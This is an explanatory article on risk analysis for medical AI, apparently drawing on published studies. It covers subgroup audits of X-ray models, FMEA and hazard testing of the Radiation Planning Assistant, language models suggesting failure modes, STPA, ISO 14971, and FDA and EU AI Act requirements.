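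The hip-fracture team excluded hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the single-hip images, because they considered fractures around implants a distinct type of injury. The system recognises these images and leaves them out automatically, but the audit does not show how the fracture detector would perform if one got through. The hospital treats only adults, so the results do not apply to children.

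Missing information about patients or equipment can also limit an audit. The team had no data on race or ethnicity and did not know which X-ray machines produced the Adelaide images, so they couldn't compare performance between ethnic groups or machines, even though the test set may well have contained enough images to do so.

The results depend on the auditor too. The study's lead author, a radiologist, defined the fracture types, labelled them and carried out the audit. Another radiologist might have noticed a different pattern in the ten errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that an auditor can overlook rare but dangerous subgroups, and that new treatments can make a list of subgroups outdated.

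The audit also took place before anyone used the model on patients, so it could not measure how often doctors would accept a wrong result. The team planned a randomised trial for the next stage. Identifying failures that no test set contains, such as a fault in a connection the hospital has yet to install, still requires listing what could go wrong at each step of the process.

### Automated searches for weak subgroups

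Labelling every possible subgroup by hand would take far too long. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried k-means clustering, a simple automated method that sorts images into a chosen number of groups according to the features the network has extracted from them. They then compared the groups' error rates and checked what the images in the worst group had in common.

For the collapsed-lung model, drains were visible in 84% of the images in the group with few errors but only 17% of those in the group with many. A radiologist comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. The method did not work on the arm X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

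*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a possible reason why clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't matter for the diagnosis, such as those between scanners, so its features may not separate the images by scanner even when image quality affects accuracy. But networks don't always learn to ignore such differences. The foundation models for tissue slides, for example, strongly encoded the medical centre. Whether clustering can find a scanner-related subgroup therefore probably depends on the model.

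Developers can test a model by age, sex or machine only if someone recorded that information. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a method, CAPRA, for exposing subgroups when these records are incomplete or missing. It is meant to complement training methods that improve a model's performance on its weakest group, since many of those methods require developers to know the groups beforehand.

Known subgroups can also be misleading because they overlap. If a model misses more cancers in older women, the cause could be their age or a type of lesion more common among them. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for such overlaps when evaluating a model that classified small regions of mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, still increased the risk of a missed abnormality after adjustment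 for breast density, race and age. Breast density was not significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but it affected false alarms.

None of these methods can show whether a subgroup matters to patients. A clustering program can group six X-rays with a high error rate, but a clinician still has to recognise Paget's disease in them and judge what a missed fracture would mean for the patient. Oakden-Rayner wrote in 2021 that labelling, subgroup testing and audits by people were time-consuming but the only reliable methods then available. Liu and colleagues add that few clinicians have the training to carry them out, so a hospital that wants to audit its models may have to train someone first.

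## A failure list for automated radiotherapy planning, and what regulators require

An audit finds only the failures that its test images provoke. Others arise when staff edit, approve or pass on a model's output, and a team has to list these in advance. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston has repeatedly made such lists for its Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), a web-based program for clinics with few specialists, mainly in poorer countries. *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* reports that the program had been in clinical use for over a year by early 2026.

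The RPA draws contours (outlines of organs and treatment targets on each CT slice) and then drafts a radiotherapy plan. A user first uploads the CT scan and a service request, which gives the prescription and the part of the body to treat. One staff member approves the scan and a radiation oncologist approves the request. For some cancers, staff then correct the contours and upload them again before the RPA calculates the plan. The clinic imports the finished plan into its own software, recalculates the dose and runs its usual checks.

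### 290 failure modes in 30 hours of meetings

*Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2021) describes how physicists, physicians, radiation therapists, treatment planners, developers and quality-improvement staff assessed the RPA before clinics used it. They held 20 meetings of 90 minutes, where everyone discussed and scored each failure mode on Task Group 100's scales. They listed 290 failure modes, an average of about six minutes for each. Of these, 164 can also occur in manual planning, and 126 are specific to the RPA.

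The mean risk priority number (RPN) was 56.3 and the highest was 486. The team set a threshold of 125 for action, and 21 failure modes exceeded it. The ten highest came from automation bias, operator errors and software errors. The developers removed unnecessary input fields from the interface, and training put more emphasis on reviewing the output. When the team scored the list again, the mean had fallen to 33.7 and the maximum to 288, still more than twice the threshold.

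Nealon and colleagues conclude that FMEA is an effective way to reduce risk. However, the second round of scores reflects what the team expected its changes to achieve and does not show that users made fewer mistakes. An earlier and smaller FMEA of the same program, *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, is more careful. It calls FMEA inherently subjective, warns that the results may not represent the true risk, and describes continuous monitoring as vital.

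De Biase and colleagues report that the largest group of the 290 failure modes concerned editing, reviewing and uploading contours. They don't explain why, but the probable reason is the amount of manual work. The user corrects the contours in another program, uploads the file, matches each structure's name to the name the RPA uses, and pages through a PDF that shows every slice. The user could pick an old version of the file, lose part of a contour or confuse two names. A step with many manual actions gets many entries in an FMEA even if the contouring model is excellent.

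*Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (2025) also gave higher risk ratings to the points where people interact with the automated system than to its technical parts. The main concerns were that staff might misjudge the output when the model generalised poorly, and that they might gradually lose their own skills.

### Planted errors that nobody noticed

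The detection scores in such a list are guesses until someone tests them. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested them in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* by planting errors from the FMEA in patient data. They told the reviewers that the purpose was to evaluate how easy the program was to use, and did not mention possible errors.

| Check | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share caught |
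|---|---|---|---|
| Service request | 4 trainee oncologists | Wrong prescription, wrong lymph-node region | 75% |
| Service request, redesigned | 5 other trainees | The same | 100% |
| CT scan | 5 radiation therapists | Body partly cut off, two kinds of misplaced reference point | 87% |
| Contours, after a restart | Medical physicists | Ten missing slices in a target contour | 0% |

The redesign is a good example of a hazard analysis leading to a measurable improvement. Reviewers had complained that the form presented the choice of lymph-node regions as a dense list. After the developers changed the layout, a new group of reviewers caught every error.

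The contour check went much worse. The first physicist caught one of two errors, but then a bug in the display of contour edits forced the team to start again. After the restart, every physicist missed a ten-slice gap in the target for a cervical cancer, although anyone scrolling through the images could have seen it. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. They also said the PDF was too long and they weren't used to being responsible for contours.

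In the FMEA, this failure had an O of 3, a D of 5 and an RPN of 120, just below the threshold for action. A D of 5 means that 2% of such errors go unnoticed. If the true rate were below 37%, three physicists in a row would all miss the error less than 5% of the time. The D should therefore be 10, which raises the RPN to 240. Nealon and colleagues decided not to rely on this step and to require a thorough review by the radiation oncologist before final approval. This is sensible, but the experiment did not test whether oncologists would catch the gap.

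One therapist pointed out every error in the CT scans aloud but was distracted and approved all of the scans anyway. A detection score normally covers only whether someone notices a failure, not whether they then act on it.

### What four language models added

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find failures that the experts had missed. Physicists, software developers and quality engineers with at least three years' experience with the RPA each chose one of four models: ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning or OSS-120B. They could prompt it however they liked, and one participant gave the model the RPA's user manual.

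The models produced 190 candidates. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 (42%) that earlier analyses of the RPA had not included. Some of the rejections are debatable. The team rejected the possibility of the RPA processing an MRI scan because this was outside the normal workflow, but improper inputs are by definition outside the normal workflow. Clinical users said the program was good at flagging incompatible inputs, which is a reason to give the failure a low score but not to leave it off the list.

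The experts then scored the 79 new entries without looking at the models' scores. Three exceeded the threshold of 125:

| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skip quality checks because they assume that someone or something else has done them | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| Responsibility silently passes to others | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| Nobody has the task of validating contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

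Software errors accounted for 40 of the 79 entries, but all three high-risk entries concerned who is responsible for what, so the number of entries in a category is a poor guide to its risk.

The novelty of the first failure mode is also debatable, because the 2021 list already included "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues argue that the cause is different, because users trust the automated plan too much in the older entry but misunderstand who is responsible for checking it in the new one. An unchecked plan reaches the patient in both cases, so the number of new failure modes depends on how finely a team separates causes.

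The models were much less useful for scoring. They gave an average severity of 7.3, compared with the experts' 4.1, and an average D of 5.4 instead of 2.8, so their mean RPN was 110 instead of 36. Part of this gap arose because the team kept the higher RPN whenever two models proposed the same failure.

The ranking is more informative because exaggerating every score equally would not change it. The concordance index, the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order, was 0.53. Ordering each pair at random would give 0.5, though Nair and colleagues call the result modest agreement. The models' scores were therefore almost no help in deciding which failures to tackle first.

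Two groups of clinical users in South Africa reviewed the ten highest-ranked entries. They found the confusion about responsibility plausible but said their own rules reduced the risk by requiring physicists to check the plans and oncologists to review them last. They were more concerned about accidentally exporting the wrong plan, which is similar to the ninth-ranked entry. Most of the failures had never occurred in their clinics.

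The study had no control group of experts who spent the same time looking for new failures without a language model. Experts might have found some of the 79 in another round of meetings. The results support using a model as an inexpensive way to get more suggestions for experts to sort, but they don't show that it finds failures people can't.

### How complete can a list be?

The first FMEA of the RPA covered one simple treatment for cervical cancer and had 68 failure modes. The larger analysis had 290, and the language models added 79. These additions had a mean RPN of 36, about the same as the 33.7 for the older list after the improvements. This suggests that the larger analysis had missed more than minor failures, although different people scored the two lists.

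The length of a failure list doesn't show how complete it is. In the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, FMEAs of radiosurgery, which treats small targets with very precise beams, list between 99 and 409 failure modes. A Brazilian study of radiosurgery at three sites found 104, 135 and 146. Some of this variation reflects real differences between clinics, but one team may also write "wrong contour" where another writes ten separate entries.

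Ecologists have a method for estimating how many fish a lake contains from two separate catches, and it works in principle for failure modes too. If two teams independently list n₁ and n₂ failures, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team lists 100 failures, another lists 80, and 40 are on both lists. The estimated total is 200. Together, the teams have found 140 different failures, so about 60 are on neither list.

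This calculation isn't possible for the RPA, because Nair and colleagues do not report how many of the experts' failure modes the language models also generated. The researchers also used the models specifically to look for new failure modes, so the two searches were not independent. Even with two independent teams, the estimate would probably be too low, because both would miss failures that are hard for anyone to imagine.

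A more practical test is whether a new group finds any serious failures. The list of 290 was incomplete by that standard, because three of the additions were above the team's own threshold. A clinic can eventually stop holding meetings, but it should keep adding failures it learns about from tests, incident reports and other hospitals.

### Does FMEA suit machine learning?

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) conclude in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that existing failure analyses such as FMEA, which the car industry's main functional safety standard requires, also apply to machine learning. They acknowledge that machine learning has faults of its own, such as a poor training set or an unsuitable network structure. But they argue that these faults can only raise the model's error rate, and that each error is an incorrect output for some input, which is also how most ordinary software fails.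 The Bern table follows the same logic, with "faulty model prediction" as the failure mode and three possible causes.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues against relying on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) alone. FMEA originated in hardware engineering, where people know how often a part breaks and how long a repair takes. A model's failures are systematic, and treating them as random does not reveal the design problem that causes them. She also objects that FMEA concentrates on parts, so it misses failures that emerge only from the system as a whole. She would keep FMEA for individual components within a broader risk assessment.

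Her first objection is right about the occurrence score. The same model can have very different failure rates in two clinics, as the breast-screening examples showed. But her own framework also ranks hazards by likelihood and severity. She leaves open how to determine the likelihood, which is no easier to estimate under her method.

The second objection is less convincing for medicine, where an FMEA usually follows the steps of a process rather than the parts of a machine. The RPA team's highest-ranked failures included automation bias, an interaction between a person and a program. An FMEA of the contouring model alone would not have included it.

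A model can also contribute to harm through accurate outputs, according to a paper by Smith, Denney and Pai that Gupta (2020) summarises in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*. In the paper's example, a self-driving car correctly follows the visible lane markings into the wrong lane because other markings are missing. The heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm during heart attacks may be a medical example.

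Salay and colleagues would probably accept this point, because they also recommend widening the standard's definition of a hazard to include harm from interactions between people and vehicles when nothing has malfunctioned. Their example is a driver who stops monitoring the steering because the automation seems smarter than it is. The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A list of wrong outputs may be enough for analyzing the model itself, but it is too narrow for analyzing the clinic that uses the model.

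Burton proposes a version of FMEA that avoids treating errors as random. The failure modes are the model's insufficiencies, meaning things it has not learned to do well, and the team looks for the inputs that trigger them. Hardware faults remain a matter for the existing standards. The overall failure rate is then a sum over the triggers:

failure rate = Σ (share of patients with the trigger × failure rate among those patients)

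The South African users said the RPA had difficulty with some patients who had already had surgery. If such patients make up 4% of a clinic's patients and a quarter of them get a seriously wrong contour, they add one percentage point to the clinic's failure rate. A clinic can count these patients in its records and measure the failure rate among them in a test. The resulting estimate is easier to defend than a single guess for O. But the sum includes only the triggers someone has thought of, so the problem of completeness remains.

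### Listing unsafe actions

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which starts from the interactions between a system's components. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA does so because many accidents result from unsafe interactions between components that are all working correctly. An analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, the processes they control and the feedback they receive, then asks which control actions could be unsafe.

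Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, apply STPA to software that analyses a patient's data and suggests a diagnosis. They work in four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as harm to the patient or a delayed treatment decision, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a clinician relying too heavily on the software.
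2. Draw the control structure. The software informs the clinician, who decides on the treatment.
3. Identify unsafe control actions by asking what happens if someone acts when they shouldn't, fails to act, or acts at the wrong time.
4. Work out scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might occur, such as a misleading explanation or missing feedback.

An invented example shows how the third step works. A radiologist reads a chest CT with an AI that marks lung nodules, and the control action is signing the report:

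| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The radiologist leaves a report unsigned because the AI and an earlier report disagree |
| Provided when unsafe | The radiologist signs a report that repeats the AI's measurement of the wrong nodule |
| Too early | The radiologist signs before the AI has analysed all the images |
| Too late | The radiologist waits for an AI result that will never arrive |

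An action can be hazardous because it comes too early. Suppose a scanner sends two series of images, and the AI finishes the first in a minute. The viewer then shows the message "AI analysis complete", although the AI has analyzed only that series. The radiologist sees no marks, assumes that the AI has checked everything, and signs the report. Two minutes later, the AI marks a nodule in the second series, but nobody looks at the scan again.

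In this scenario the scanner, the model and the viewer all work as their developers intended, so a search for broken parts or wrong outputs would find nothing. The remedy is to require the viewer to show which series the AI has analysed and to alert the radiologist if a result arrives after the signature. A careful FMEA of the workflow could also have found this failure, but STPA prompts the team to ask about timing every time.

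The method has its own weaknesses. Hagiwara and colleagues list excessive reliance on the software as a hazard, and the corresponding constraint is that clinicians must not rely on it too heavily. This constraint only restates the hazard as a prohibition, and it is useful only once someone turns it into a testable design feature. The analysis also omits data quality, image acquisition and algorithmic failures, so it complements an examination of the three causes in the Bern table but cannot replace it.

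*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) also found that most of the studies it surveyed considered only how a system operates after deployment. They would therefore miss decisions made during development, such as training a model on images from a single manufacturer.

STPA also produces no scores. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covered 62 studies, of which 75% used FMEA and 10% used STPA. One of these studies applied both methods to radiosurgery. The FMEA listed 132 failure modes, eight of which exceeded its threshold. The STPA listed 83 unsafe actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them, with no ranking. Omitting scores avoids the dubious arithmetic of the RPN, but a clinic with limited time still has to decide which of the 472 scenarios to deal with first.

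### The ISO 14971 risk process

Manufacturers can choose between these methods. ISO 14971 (current edition 2019) prescribes a process for managing risk, but not a technique or an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer describes the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, estimates the risks and compares them with criteria set in advance. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it, checks that the measure works and considers whether it creates new risks. It then weighs the remaining risk against the benefits and keeps collecting information after the device is on sale.

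The standard ranks safer design first among ways to reduce risk, followed by protective measures such as alarms, and then information and training. A warning and a training video were not enough for the missing slices in the RPA's contours. A program could easily detect a gap of ten slices and reject the file, which would be far more reliable than asking a physicist to look through a long PDF.

Unlike FMEA, ISO 14971 has no separate score for detection. Whether someone notices the failure is part of the probability of harm:

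P(harm) = P(failure) × P(nobody catches it) × P(harm if nobody catches it)

According to the FMEA scores, a gap in the contour would occur in 0.05% of plans and the physicist would miss 2% of these gaps, so one plan in 100,000 would have a missed gap. If physicists instead miss at least 37% of such gaps, at least one plan in about 5,400 would have one. The probability rises more than eighteenfold, but the RPN only doubles. A manufacturer that uses FMEA for its risk file should therefore convert the scores back into probabilities before deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

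The companion for machine learning is BS/AAMI 34971, which the British standards body BSI and the American medical instrumentation association AAMI published in 2023. It keeps the ISO process and adds examples of problems to look for, including biased data, excessive trust in the output and models that change after release. It is guidance and adds no requirements. Hagiwara and colleagues criticise it for concentrating on robustness, fairness and data quality more than on the interaction between clinicians and AI. This seems a little harsh, since excessive trust is one of its topics, but it does not give manufacturers a method for analysing that problem.

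### Requirements in the United States

American manufacturers must have a quality system that includes risk management. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that refers to ISO 14971 for guidance on risk management. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which the FDA issued as a draft in January 2025, gives more specific recommendations. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even when final, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions during review.

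The draft covers the whole life of a product. It recommends that manufacturers describe the training and test data, report performance in relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the model after release. It also identifies the risk that users will misunderstand the output or lack the information to interpret it. Through a separate route, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes to a model. In principle, a company could use such a plan to adjust the model's thresholds after each scanner upgrade without a new submission.

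The evidence behind a clearance may still include little about the people who use the product. Innolitics' *Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA)*, a copy of FDA device data, describes a test that compared the program's output with clinical plans from five sites. The pass rates were supposed to differ by no more than 5%, and most structures met this criterion, but some differed by 6% to 13%. These figures measure the quality of the output but not how often staff catch the remaining errors.

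### Requirements in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Manufacturers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether inside the system or in its surroundings, and solutions can include backups and fail-safe plans. They must also have suitable protection against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

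Article 15 covers all three causes in the Bern table as well as deliberate attacks, but it sets no numerical limits. A manufacturer could not tell from it whether the jump in recall rates in Aberdeen would count as a breach. That depends on technical standards and on what the company claimed about its product.

Other articles deal with the problems that ranked highest in the RPA studies. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clinic that assigned nobody to validate contours would then have a legal problem as well as a safety problem.

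An AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. Most diagnostic software needs one. The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had moved these duties to 2 August 2028 for products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment.

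Until then, the Medical Device Regulation continues to apply, and it already requires risk management and clinical evidence. The rules may change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. Most of the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, would then no longer apply to them directly, and the EU would have to introduce equivalent duties through its medical device rules.
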